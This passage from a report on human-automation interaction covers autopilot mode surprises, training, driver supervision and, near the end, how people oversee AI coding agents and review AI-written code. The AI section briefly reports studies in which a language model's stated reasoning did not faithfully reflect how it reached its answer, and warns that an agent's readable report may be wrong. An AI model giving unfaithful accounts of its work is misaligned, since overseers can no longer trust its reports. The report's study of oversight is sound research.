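Another autopilot has a fault that better knowledge alone cannot fix. In *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000) worked out the autopilot's rules from extensive sessions in a flight simulator. They argue that the machine's behaviour, the task, the user's model of the machine and the information on the display all have to match. The user's model only has to be good enough for the task. For example, most drivers of an automatic car never need to know which gear it is in, but a driver going down a steep, icy hill may need to.

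This autopilot starts to level off when

distance left to climb = (climb rate)² ÷ (2 × levelling-off acceleration).

Suppose the acceleration is one-twentieth of gravity (an invented figure). An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute will enter capture mode about 345 feet below its target. At 4,000 feet per minute it will do so about 1,380 feet below, because doubling the rate quadruples the distance.

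The pilot may change the target altitude after capture has begun. If the aircraft is climbing and the new target is above the altitude at which capture began, the autopilot accepts it. If the new target is below that altitude, the autopilot leaves capture mode and the aircraft keeps climbing with no altitude limit.

Two hypothetical aircraft are climbing to 10,000 feet. The faster one enters capture mode at about 8,620 feet and the slower one at about 9,655. By 9,700 feet they are climbing at the same rate, because the faster one has already slowed down. A controller tells both crews to go to 9,000 feet instead, and both pilots dial in the new altitude. The faster aircraft's autopilot accepts 9,000 feet as its target, but the slower aircraft keeps climbing without an altitude limit.

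The displays show the target, the selected vertical speed, the active mode and the current altitude, but not the altitude at which capture began. Even a pilot who knows the rule cannot apply it without having noticed the altitude when capture began. An analyst can find this problem from the rules and a list of what the displays show, before anyone builds the aircraft.

### What the analyst assumes about the user

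Every analysis of this kind compares the machine with a mental model, but analysts cannot observe a pilot's mental model directly. Rushby and colleagues recommend a generic model, which an analyst can take from training manuals or from a simple requirement such as "this button should behave like a toggle". They reason that the aim is to find designs that are likely to cause confusion, and that one individual's beliefs would do little to help with this.

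However, real pilots' models vary too much for any single model to represent them all. When Mauro and colleagues asked pilots about a late change of target during capture, much like the one in the slower aircraft above, about half could explain what happened, but 42% gave no acceptable explanation. If the checker finds a surprise, this variation matters little, because a design that would confuse many pilots is worth fixing anyway. It matters more if the checker finds none, because that result applies only to pilots who think as the analyst assumed.

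A group led by Nancy Leveson compared flight management software with what its manual would lead a pilot to expect. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, describes a system that stops a descent if the aircraft is over a speed limit when it is 750 feet above the altitude where that limit applies, then resumes the descent once the speed has fallen. A message about the speed appears, but the mode annunciations do not change, so the pilot has no direct sign that the stop is intended. The group also found that the manual and the software specification gave different conditions for starting an early descent. They based the example on a guide to the MD-11 but made up much of the detail, so it demonstrates the method and is not evidence about that aircraft.

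Mode analysis would miss many surprises, though it is hard to say how many. Trippe and Mauro classed only 10 of their 234 reported surprises as unexpected mode changes. The method could catch more than those 10, because they sorted reports by what surprised the crew. They might well have put the MD-88 case under altitude deviations, of which there were 33. But comparing modes would not reveal a failed sensor or a mistyped number unless the analyst had thought to include it.

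The method also shows only that a surprise is possible, not how often pilots will turn the wheel at the wrong moment. Rushby acknowledges that it does not cover a pilot who is too busy or cannot recall the right model. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) combined a model checker with a simulation to find problems early in design. A checker covers every sequence of events in a simplified world, while a simulation can follow the aircraft's changing speed and height, but only in the situations somebody chooses to run.

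### Studying work that does not exist yet

A model checker can compare a new autopilot's behavior with a pilot's expectations because an analyst can write down both, but nobody can write down in advance how pilots will work with the autopilot after two years. David Woods and Sidney Dekker called this the envisioned world problem in *Anticipating the effects of technological change* (2000). Designers study how people do a job now in order to build a tool for it, but the tool will change the job, so the work they most need to study won't exist until they have finished the tool.

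Woods and Dekker described several weaknesses in how people imagine a future system. Different groups picture different versions of it, and each version is vague about much of the daily work. People may ignore what happened when similar systems were introduced elsewhere. The system's supporters tend to be too confident that it will have the effects they intend and no others.

The envisioned world problem makes forecasting harder but not impossible, as the bar-code system in the veterans' hospitals illustrates. An observer who followed nurses before the system arrived could see them giving medicines from paper charts. She could not have watched them deal with a drug that had vanished from the screen, because paper charts do not delete drugs automatically. But she could have asked what would happen to a late dose, and someone who knew the software might have found the problem.

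### Why an aid may reasonably go unused

Some changes in behaviour follow simply from the effort of using a system, which designers can estimate in advance. An autopilot takes over some work but adds the work of programming it, switching it on and switching it off. In *Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction* (1993), Alex Kirlik points out that this added work can outweigh the benefit.

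In *Acquisition and production of skilled behavior in dynamic decision-making tasks*, Kirlik (1991) presented a model that predicts when people will use an automated aid. Three of its inputs describe the person's other tasks: how often they come up, how long they take, and how harmful it is to delay them. The other three describe the aid: how long it takes to switch on, how long to switch off, and how well it performs compared with the person.

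An invented example shows how these inputs interact. An operator steers a vehicle by hand and also has to answer messages. The autopilot takes four seconds to switch on and three to switch off.

- If a message takes five seconds, the operator spends seven seconds on the autopilot to free five. It is probably better to answer the message quickly and go back to steering.
- If a message takes a minute, seven seconds is a small price.
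- If short messages can wait, the operator can save up four and answer them together. Twelve messages then need 21 seconds of switching instead of 84.
- If messages arrive constantly, the operator may as well leave the autopilot on, unless it steers much worse than a person.

Kirlik applied the model to laboratory experiments in which people could use an autopilot however they liked while doing several tasks. Many did not use it as its designers had intended, and the model's results suggested that they may have been right. The autopilot worked properly, but its designers had paid too little attention to the other tasks.

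This explanation is better than calling such people under-reliant, because it gives reasons for their choice that a designer can measure and change. Halving the time it takes to switch the aid on, for example, should make people use it for shorter tasks too. However, behaviour is harder to forecast in a workplace than to explain in an experiment. The model also calculates the best strategy, but people may never discover it or may settle for one that is good enough.

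A hospital could have applied the same reasoning to bar codes by using a stopwatch to compare typing seven digits with wheeling a large cart to the bed and scanning a wristband that might not read. The result would have strongly suggested that nurses would type the digits. It would not have shown that some nurses would also type them to avoid waking patients or being interrupted, because a stopwatch measures only time.

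### Simulated attention and trials with prototypes

Researchers also try to simulate attention. In one approach by Christopher Wickens and others, the chance that a person looks at a display depends on how much it stands out, how much effort it takes to look there, how often it changes, and how much the information matters. A designer can use these estimates to compare layouts. A small mode indicator that seldom changes and sits among busier instruments will get few looks, so a mode change is likely to go unnoticed.

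Researchers have built such models into software tools for designers, along with the finding that people recover worse from failures when the degree of automation is high. The doubts about whether that finding holds for experts also apply to the tools. The tools also require information about what the operator expects, which changes with experience. A pilot who has seen a thousand uneventful descents will expect fewer changes than a pilot in their first week on the aircraft.

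The more direct approach is to let practitioners use a prototype. Manufacturers already have test pilots fly simulated missions, which can reveal problems that no analyst thought to put in a model. But Rushby notes that such trials cover only a small fraction of the possible combinations of pilot and automation behaviour. Rodriguez and colleagues add that simulator studies are very expensive, that dangerous errors are rare, and that people come to use automation differently over time, as the drivers with lane-centring did. Feary and Roth, in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that the risk of rare events that result from several connected factors is particularly hard to assess in a new system.

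Practitioners can also try out a future system on paper. Dekker and Woods did this with proposals to let airliners choose their own routes while controllers stepped in only when necessary. They gave controllers, pilots and airline dispatchers imaginary incidents and asked how they would handle them. This exposed a dilemma for the controllers, who would have to either step in early with little evidence that anything was wrong or wait for evidence and have little time left to act.

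An exercise like this takes few resources and can reveal that a plan gives someone an impossible job. It is weaker evidence about habits, because people can often say whether they would have enough time to solve a problem, but few would predict that they will stop checking a machine after it has worked for a month.

### Gains that turn into more work

In their 2006 book, Woods and Hollnagel offer a more general kind of forecast, in the form of regularities that they call laws. The best known is the law of stretched systems, which they credit to Lawrence Hirschhorn. It holds that every system operates at its full capacity, so people soon use any improvement to demand more output or a faster pace.

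Plenty of examples support a weak version of this law. Airlines used better training to shorten courses, and Munich taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes took bends more sharply. But such examples are easy to collect afterwards, and the law as stated does not specify how much of a gain will disappear, or how soon. If a hospital saves time and admits more patients, the law seems right, but if it saves time and doesn't admit more, a supporter can still say that the staff must have used the time for something else.

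A forecaster can make the law testable by stating an amount and a date. Suppose a new system cuts a nurse's medication round from 60 minutes to 40. If managers then give each nurse 25% more patients, the round takes 50 minutes and half the saved time is lost. With 50% more patients, the round takes 60 minutes again. A forecast that at least half the saved time will disappear within a year could be wrong, which makes it much more useful than the law alone.

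Taken literally, the law is probably too strong. American drivers, for example, do not seem to have used up all the benefit of anti-lock brakes. The law should hold best where somebody profits from extra output and can demand it. An airline gains from a shorter course and can order one, but nobody can make ordinary motorists drive faster because their brakes are better.

Woods and Hollnagel's law of fluency, which is closer to practical advice, holds that people who have adapted well to difficult work make it look easy. Designers who watch an expert will therefore tend to underestimate what the job requires, and may automate it on that basis. The law gives designers a reason to ask experts about their worst days as well as watch a normal one, though it does not predict what will go wrong.

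### What recurs and what does not

The kinds of change that follow automation are fairly predictable. People are likely to check a consistently reliable machine less often, especially when they have other work. They will look for a way round a step that is slow and seems to achieve little. They will avoid confusing functions if familiar ones do the job. If someone benefits from more output, part of whatever the automation saves will probably go into producing more. A design team can write these expectations down before the system exists, and can link them to particular features by timing tasks and asking who benefits.

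The particular form workarounds will take is much harder to foresee. A hospital could have expected nurses to avoid scanning wristbands, but it could hardly have expected one ward to keep copies of the bar codes on door frames and another to keep them on a belt ring. Details like these depend on things such as the width of a doorway or the battery life of a laptop, which the designers may not know. A local trial can reveal some of them. The details matter for safety because only some workarounds show up in the computer's log.

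Other changes depend on events that nobody has foreseen. Naikar and Elix describe a field study of American aircraft carriers, whose crews have a strict formal hierarchy. During complex operations, the crews switched to a looser arrangement in which junior sailors could make critical decisions without approval. No plan specified when they would do this, and who did what varied from one occasion to the next. Naikar and Elix therefore propose that designers map the range of ways people could organise the work instead of trying to predict one. They leave testing this idea to future research.

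People also react to forecasts. If a hospital predicts that nurses will type numbers instead of scanning, and buys smaller carts to prevent this, the nurses may scan after all. The forecast will then have been useful even though it did not come true.

No theory yet uses these recurring patterns to predict how large an effect will be in a new workplace. Vu and colleagues wrote that research on automated office work still lacked a theory to explain why automation's effects differ. A designer can therefore predict with some confidence that nurses will bypass a slow scanner, but not how many will do it, how they will do it, or whether anyone will notice.

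## Which changes in design and training reduce surprises?

Designers can make surprises easier to notice and correct, even if they cannot foresee every one. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue that automated systems need observability and directability from the start. Observability is how well people can see what a system is doing and will do next, and directability is how easily they can redirect it while it is working.

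The Boeing 737-300 had problems with both design and training. Its displays did not make it obvious that the altitude set on the control panel would block a programmed descent, and seven of the 20 pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator study did not know any way to make the autopilot stop following the radio beams that guide a landing.

Neither feature is much use alone, because the pilot has to notice that the aircraft is about to turn the wrong way and also have a quick way to stop it.

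### Ten demands on a machine team player

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) begins with how people work together. Team members agree to cooperate, usually without saying so. They can predict and redirect one another, and they maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share.

This takes effort even among people. At an army exercise, the researchers watched a brigade commander call a staff member to make sure he had seen an important update on a shared screen. Everyone could see the update, but the commander couldn't tell from the screen who had noticed it.

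The table lists the ten demands that Klein and colleagues place on machines. The examples are illustrative, and several are based on the failures described earlier.

| Demand | Example in a cockpit or control room |
|---|---|
| Signal when it can no longer do its part | A warning sounds when the autopilot disconnects |
| Keep track of what people are trying to do | The computer detects that the crew has programmed a descent but not lowered the panel altitude |
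| Be predictable | A button does the same thing in every mode |
| Be directable | One obvious button always releases the autopilot from the landing beams |
| Show its status and intentions | The display shows where the aircraft will start to level off |
| Respond to people's signals | The stabiliser motor stops when the pilot pulls against it |
| Negotiate goals | The computer shows that it cannot meet both a speed limit and an altitude limit, and asks which to keep |
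| Plan jointly | The crew can change one part of a route without re-entering the rest |
| Help direct attention | A controller in a power plant gives notice that it is running out of room to compensate for a leak |
| Keep the effort of coordination down | A new cruise speed carries over to the descent page |

Some of these demands conflict. A machine that adapts to each operator's habits may fit the work better, but it becomes harder to predict. Klein and colleagues did not think any machine existing or foreseeable at the time could cooperate as fully as a person, and they expected that future machines might at best resemble a young child or a novice. Their list is a guide for research, and they did not measure how much meeting any of the demands would reduce errors.

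Their example of ice on a wing shows why the demand about attention is hard to meet. If ice reduces the lift on one side, the autopilot can hold the aircraft level by moving the controls the other way. The crew may notice nothing until the autopilot can no longer correct for the ice, and they then have to take over an aircraft that is already difficult to fly.

Designers who add an alarm must choose when it sounds. An alarm that sounds when the autopilot has used half of its available control may go off in ordinary rough air, while one that sounds at 95% leaves the crew little time. Klein and colleagues argue that any fixed threshold will usually be too early or too late, because the right moment depends on the situation. A gauge that continuously showed how much of its available control the autopilot was using would not need a threshold, but the pilots would have to look at it.

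### Signals that pilots can feel

Mode annunciations have the same weakness, since pilots have to look straight at them. In *Good vibrations* (1999), Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter tested a signal that pilots could feel instead. They asked 21 flight instructors to fly a simulator of a computerised airliner and detect mode changes that nobody had commanded. A third of the instructors had only the usual visual display, a third had only a small vibrating device on the wrist, and a third had both.

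The instructors with only the display noticed 83% of the changes, while those in the two groups with vibration noticed nearly all of them, according to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000). Vibration cut the response time from about five seconds to two for one event, and by about a second for most of the others.

Sarter adds in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* that the advantage was greatest when the pilots were busiest. The vibrations did not make pilots worse at following the flight path or spotting other traffic. Pilots could also tell two kinds of mode change apart by whether the buzz was on the inner or outer wrist, and they confused the two in only seven of 168 cases.

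Sarter also describes an experiment with signals at the edge of the pilot's vision, such as a strip of light along the bottom of the screens. These worked better than the usual annunciations, but pilots still missed many changes. Later work suggested that such signals are hard to notice against a moving background of similar colours, which is typical of a modern cockpit.

Pilots sometimes missed the vibration when they were using that arm to work the controls, and the shaking of a real aircraft might mask it. A harder problem is deciding which mode changes should trigger it. Crews expect many of the changes that nobody commands, such as levelling off at the chosen altitude. The computer can detect whether a pilot commanded a change, but not whether the pilot expected it. A device that vibrated for every uncommanded change would often alert pilots to changes they already expected, and they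 might learn to ignore it.

The experiment also tested only whether pilots noticed a change. In Sarter's later eye-tracking study, 747-400 pilots did not always understand such changes.

### Showing what the automation is doing

Designers can help people understand an automated system and notice its changes by making it more transparent. The screen of a transparent system directly shows what the automation is responsible for, what its goal is, and what effect it is having.

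*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes how Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested this principle in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. They concluded that transparency may be a powerful remedy where hidden automation affects individual components of a plant, such as a valve. But they warned designers not to assume that it works for automation that behaves more like an independent agent. One possible reason is that an agent's plans and reasons take up more of the screen and take longer to read than a small symbol showing that a computer is holding a valve open.

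The same pair and a colleague discuss a further use of transparency in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (2020). When automation fails in a nuclear plant, the company that runs the plant and the regulator also need to be able to trace what the automation did.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a scheme with three levels of transparency for systems that give advice. The system shows what it proposes to do, then why, then what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is. An autopilot built this way might show that it was leaving vertical speed mode because airspeed was low, and that the climb would slow to about 500 feet per minute. The 737-300 showed only the mode change, as a few letters.

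*Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, in which transparency had, on average, a large positive effect on accuracy and a medium one on speed. A systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reports that people responded faster to minor and major system upsets when displays made the automation's work visible.

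However, the meta-analysis also found that transparency made people depend more on the automation. This helps only when the automation is right, because a clear explanation can make bad advice more convincing. In some experiments transparency brought no benefit, and in at least one it made decisions less accurate because people agreed too readily with the machine.

The kind of information also seems to matter. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which novices received automated advice on managing uncrewed vehicles. They used the advice more accurately when the system was more transparent, but not when it displayed how confident it was. This may be because people can check reasons against the facts but have to take a confidence rating on trust. The paper notes that studies of experts in more realistic settings have generally found benefits from transparency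 as well, but it urges care with decisions that people must make quickly, such as those in ship navigation.

### Practising for surprise

Airlines cannot redesign the aircraft they already own, but they can change how they train crews. Pilots traditionally practise emergencies they know are coming. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues tested how well pilots apply such practice when the emergency is unexpected.

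The experiment tested recovery from a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. To recover, the pilot has to push the nose down, even though the aircraft is already losing height. Twenty airline pilots with an average of about 7,000 flying hours first practised eight recoveries in a moving simulator, four of them from stalls. Each then met the same stall twice, once expecting it and once not, in an order that varied between pilots.

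The researchers told the pilot that the expected stall would come as the aircraft crossed a landmark. Before the surprise stall, they told him that the session had moved on to a study of sensory illusions. They then asked him to rate his motion sickness on a scale displayed beside the throttles. As he looked away, a sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

| Step in the recovery | Pilots who met the standard, expected stall | Pilots who met the standard, surprise stall |
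|---|---|---|
| Switch off the autothrottle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push the nose down first, before any strong roll or rudder input | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push down promptly and for long enough to prevent further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help keep the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen of the pilots met fewer standards when the stall surprised them, and none met more. They had practised the recovery only minutes earlier, so they had little time to forget it. They also took about two seconds longer to respond and lost nearly 200 feet more height, partly because they had been looking away.

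All the pilots recovered safely in both conditions. Several had not met the standards even when they expected the stall, and Landman and colleagues accept that fuller training might have protected them from the effect of surprise. Wind caused the stall rather than the autopilot, so the experiment shows how surprise affects a practised response but not how pilots diagnose a confusing mode.

In *Managing Startle and Surprise in the Cockpit* (2019), Annemarie Landman then looked for better ways to train pilots. She compared two groups of ten pilots who practised the same responses. One group practised in varied conditions and a mixed order, with little warning of what was coming. The other practised in constant conditions and was always told what would happen and how to respond. In a new situation, the first group was more likely to use the practised skills and made more successful landings.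 The groups were small, but the result fits Sarter and Woods's complaint about training by "recipe".

Varied practice prepares pilots best for problems related to those they have practised. Landman tested a checklist for wholly new problems, in which the pilot relaxes, calls out the basic readings, describes the problem and makes a plan. Twelve pilots who learned the checklist were better at planning ahead and making decisions than twelve who did not. However, their immediate responses were worse because they tended to start the checklist too soon, which could be a serious drawback during a stall at low altitude.

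Pilots also have to be willing to use a method. One airline taught its crews to respond to feeling overwhelmed by turning their heads slowly from the side window, across the instruments, to the other pilot. Very few did so in the simulator session that followed, and most had a low opinion of the method. Landman suggests that explaining a method's purpose thoroughly and practising it in the simulator would make pilots more likely to use it.

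A larger trial had more success. The Dutch aerospace centre NLR and the airline KLM developed a simple technique for managing startle and surprise and tried it on 40 KLM pilots. NLR's *Startle Effect Management* (2018) reports that the technique helped the pilots collect information after an unexpected event. Classroom teaching combined with simulator practice worked better than classroom teaching alone. The training fitted into an ordinary refresher session, but pilots would need to repeat it to keep the benefit. The pilots were volunteers, and NLR and KLM were testing their own technique.

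These methods help crews after a surprise has begun, but they don't remove its cause. British Airways' training on the A320's descent modes also left the cause of surprises in place. Training cannot prevent automation bias either, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's review.

### Which manual skills fade?

A surprised crew often takes over by hand, and Bainbridge argued that skill in manual control fades without use. Good evidence on this is scarce. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) explain in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* that a proper test is difficult to arrange because it would compare people who use automation for a long time with others who agree to do without it.

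Most studies compare pilots who already differ. One found that short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings a year. But the two groups flew different types of aircraft, and the long-haul pilots may have had less practice in the first place.

Some manual flying skills seem to fade more than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and found that the pilots' skills in controlling the aircraft and scanning the instruments were mostly intact, even if they seldom practised them. The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

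Older laboratory work also shows that people generally retain tracking tasks, such as keeping a pointer on a target, better than procedures made up of separate steps. In an experiment from 1958, people who had learned to keep a model aircraft level and pointing straight ahead returned to the task after one or two years. They were worse at first but recovered within about 15 minutes. A pilot could use a simulator session to recover the skill in this way, but may not have time to do so when the autopilot has just disconnected.

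In 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration asked airlines to permit and encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow. It suggested that they at least sometimes do so for a whole departure or arrival, and possibly for an entire flight. If Casner and colleagues are right, flying by hand with the map and computed route still on display will help less than it could, because pilots will be practising the skills they retain best. Turning those aids off would exercise the weaker skills, but it would also add to the crew's workload on a passenger flight, so a simulator may be the better place for it.

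### Keeping drivers engaged

Drivers of partly automated cars get no such refresher sessions. In *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) surveyed research from many fields on how people supervise automation and sorted the recommendations into six groups.

| Approach | Share of studies that recommended it |
|---|---|
| Support the person's attention and understanding | About 70% or more |
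| Make use of cues from the task and surroundings | About 70% or more |
| Limit how long or where the automation runs | About half |
| Select, train or reward people for good supervision | About half |
| Change how the role feels, for example by making the driver feel more in control | Under about 20% |
| Do not ask people to supervise at all | Under about 5% |

These figures show which changes researchers favour, not how well those changes work. Researchers who study supervision are perhaps unlikely to recommend abolishing it, although that would remove the problem most directly. The obvious drawback is that drivers would have to give up partial automation until cars could drive without supervision.

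Car makers mostly relied on instructions and on warnings that came after the driver had stopped paying attention. Around 2017, most of the systems that Cabrall and colleagues examined estimated attention from the steering wheel or the car's position in its lane, and only Cadillac's used a camera pointed at the driver. Tesla's had the most stages of warning. In owners' videos, the car displayed a message to hold the wheel, then beeped after about 15 seconds. After about 30 seconds, in which a car at 120 kilometres per hour travels a kilometre, it began to slow down and disabled automatic steering for the rest of the drive.

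Drivers respond to such warnings, but not always as designers intend. The Tesla drivers described earlier learned to silence them by nudging the wheel. A camera that monitors the driver is harder to fool, but it cannot show whether he has understood what he sees. Changing the automation's reliability can also keep people alert in an experiment, but no manufacturer could responsibly make a car's steering less reliable for that purpose.

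### Sharing the wheel or handing it over

De Winter and his co-authors disagree about whether drivers should supervise at all. In traded control, the person and the machine do the same task at different times, so the car steers until the driver takes over. In shared control, they do it together. A motor gently turns the steering wheel towards the path the computer has chosen while the driver holds the wheel. The driver can feel what the system is doing (observability) and push against it (directability).

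David Abbink argues that shared control avoids most of the problems of supervision because drivers keep steering, so they stay aware of the road, keep their skill and can catch the machine's errors. He accepts that traded control works in airliners, where pilots are selected and trained, fly in pairs and usually have more time to respond. Drivers have much less time. Engineers often discuss giving a driver 10 to 30 seconds to resume control safely, which at 120 kilometres per hour means detecting the problem between 330 metres and a kilometre ahead.

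One of Abbink's co-authors argues that traded control is the more promising way to make roads safer. An earlier review by de Winter and Dodou found that shared control improved driving performance only slightly compared with driving by hand. Abbink replies that shared control is meant to keep the driver involved, not to improve performance. But drivers using shared control still have to steer the whole way, so they lose most of the convenience for which people buy automation.

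Both sides accept a role for automatic emergency braking, which takes over without the driver's approval. It acts only at the last moment, when a crash may be less than a second away, so drivers have little temptation to rely on it in ordinary traffic.

The three eventually agreed that traded control works better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones. On that view, a car might steer itself on a quiet motorway and share the steering with the driver on a busier road. The driver would then need to know which of the two modes was active. Few studies have compared the two kinds of control directly.

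## Does the account hold for AI assistants and agents?

A car that switches between sharing the steering and doing all of it has only two modes, but a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, can respond to a request in countless ways. People use language models as assistants that answer questions and, increasingly, as agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code. If a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a fault, it may read the program, edit several files, run the tests and edit again before it reports back.

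Woods and Sarter expected a machine to surprise its operator when it acts without a new command, the operator's mental model of it has gaps, and its feedback is weak. AI agents can meet all three conditions.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, timed how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before finishing, asking a question or being interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds, so most users could redirect it within a minute. But the longest one in a thousand runs grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. An agent can do a lot of work based on a mistaken assumption in that time.

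There is also evidence that users misjudge these tools. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, which found that software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they had AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Newer tools may well save time, but the misjudgement matters more here than the slowdown, because the developers had just used the tools and still could not tell whether they had helped.

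An agent's feedback is weak in a different way from an autopilot's. An airliner's mode annunciations are terse but normally match what the autopilot is doing, while an agent's report is long and easy to read but may be wrong. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites several studies in which a language model's written reasoning was often not a faithful account of how it had reached its answer. Mica Endsley, known for her research on situation awareness, extended Bainbridge's argument to AI in "Ironies of artificial intelligence" (2023). One of her ironies is that the more naturally an AI communicates, the harder it is for people to judge how trustworthy it is. A programmer can check an agent's report by reading the changed code, but that is much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

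### No short list of modes

*Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (Xu, 2025) contrasts AI with older systems such as washing machines and lifts. The older systems follow fixed rules, give predictable output and wait for a person to start them, whereas AI systems can give varying output and start actions themselves. The contrast in who starts an action doesn't fully hold in aviation, where autopilots were changing modes by themselves in the 1980s. The variation in output is a bigger difference between AI and older automation.

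A pilot who is surprised once by a descent that never begins can learn to reset the panel altitude, because the aircraft will behave the same way on every flight. A language model may answer the same request differently the next time, so its users have to learn how often it goes wrong, which takes longer than learning a rule. If an agent mishandles one kind of request one time in 20, someone who tries that request ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no failure.

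Rushby's method of searching for surprises does not work on a language model, because nobody can write down a rule for how the model will respond to each event. But the software around the model still has modes. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but the user can set it to approve everything automatically. A user who expects it to ask before deleting a file when automatic approval is on has made the same kind of mode error that people make with older automation. An analyst could check these permission settings with the same tools used to check an autopilot's modes.

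### How users of a coding agent change their supervision

Anthropic's study also followed how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

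Parasuraman and Manzey's loop would predict the first change, since people check less after a machine has worked well for a while. The second change seems to contradict that prediction. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users no longer approve every step, but instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions does not show that people supervise as closely as before. A user who approves each step can correct the agent by refusing one, so has less need to interrupt. Only about a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures also cannot include mistakes that nobody noticed. People who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

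Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, people were least involved in the tasks that were probably hardest to get right. They were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

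### Twice the code for colleagues to review

When an agent writes code faster, colleagues may have more code to review. In most software companies, a programmer submits changes as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the changes become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a business software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

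| Measure | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, partly because more people were submitting them, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. By these figures, people were reviewing more than twice as many pull requests as before, yet the number that nobody reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

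The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This looks more like a limit on reviewers' time than growing trust in the AI. Reviewers can also approve without comment after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong, so the increase does not prove that they were careless.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These coarse measures miss undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain.

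The developers were not randomly assigned to use AI. In their main estimate, He and colleagues find that AI multiplied each developer's output by about 1.46, and they attribute the rest of the near-doubling to changes across the company. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its staff's use of it. But the effect on reviewers is clear evidence against the substitution myth, because reviewing changed when AI took over much of the writing. The law of stretched systems applied almost immediately, because management had decided in advance to take the gain as extra output.

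Public projects show a similar but less even pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the open-source AI code of 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. But this gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people probably account for most of it. Among what the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Coding agents were not yet in use in early 2024, so these people's work already got less review than most before agents arrived.

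Some changes are trivial and need less review, but *On Autopilot?* (2026) gives more reason for concern. In the open-source projects it studied, most pull requests that people had written with AI were closed without explicit review. When contributors who did not own the code used AI, their work got through faster and with less scrutiny than that of core members, the reverse of the pattern for work without AI. These contributors may have been doing easier tasks, a possibility the paper leaves for future research.

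### Nurses and a misleading prediction

Code review records rarely show what the reviewer would have decided without AI. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods compared judgments made with and without AI in an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant assessed ten real cases from intensive care records and rated their concern about the patient on a scale up to 10. They did this in four conditions: without AI, with an AI's percentage estimate that the patient would need emergency care, with AI notes highlighting the relevant data, and with both. The AI was an early-warning tool, not a conversational assistant, so the experiment is about following a machine's advice in general.

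Morey and his co-authors report in AI Frontiers that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

The score can fall by more than 100% because it appears to be based on how much more concern participants showed for emergency patients than for the others. Suppose that, without AI, their concern averages 7 for emergencies and 3 for other patients, a difference of 4. A 100% fall would reduce the difference to 0, and a 120% fall would make it −0.8, meaning they were slightly more concerned about the patients who weren't emergencies.

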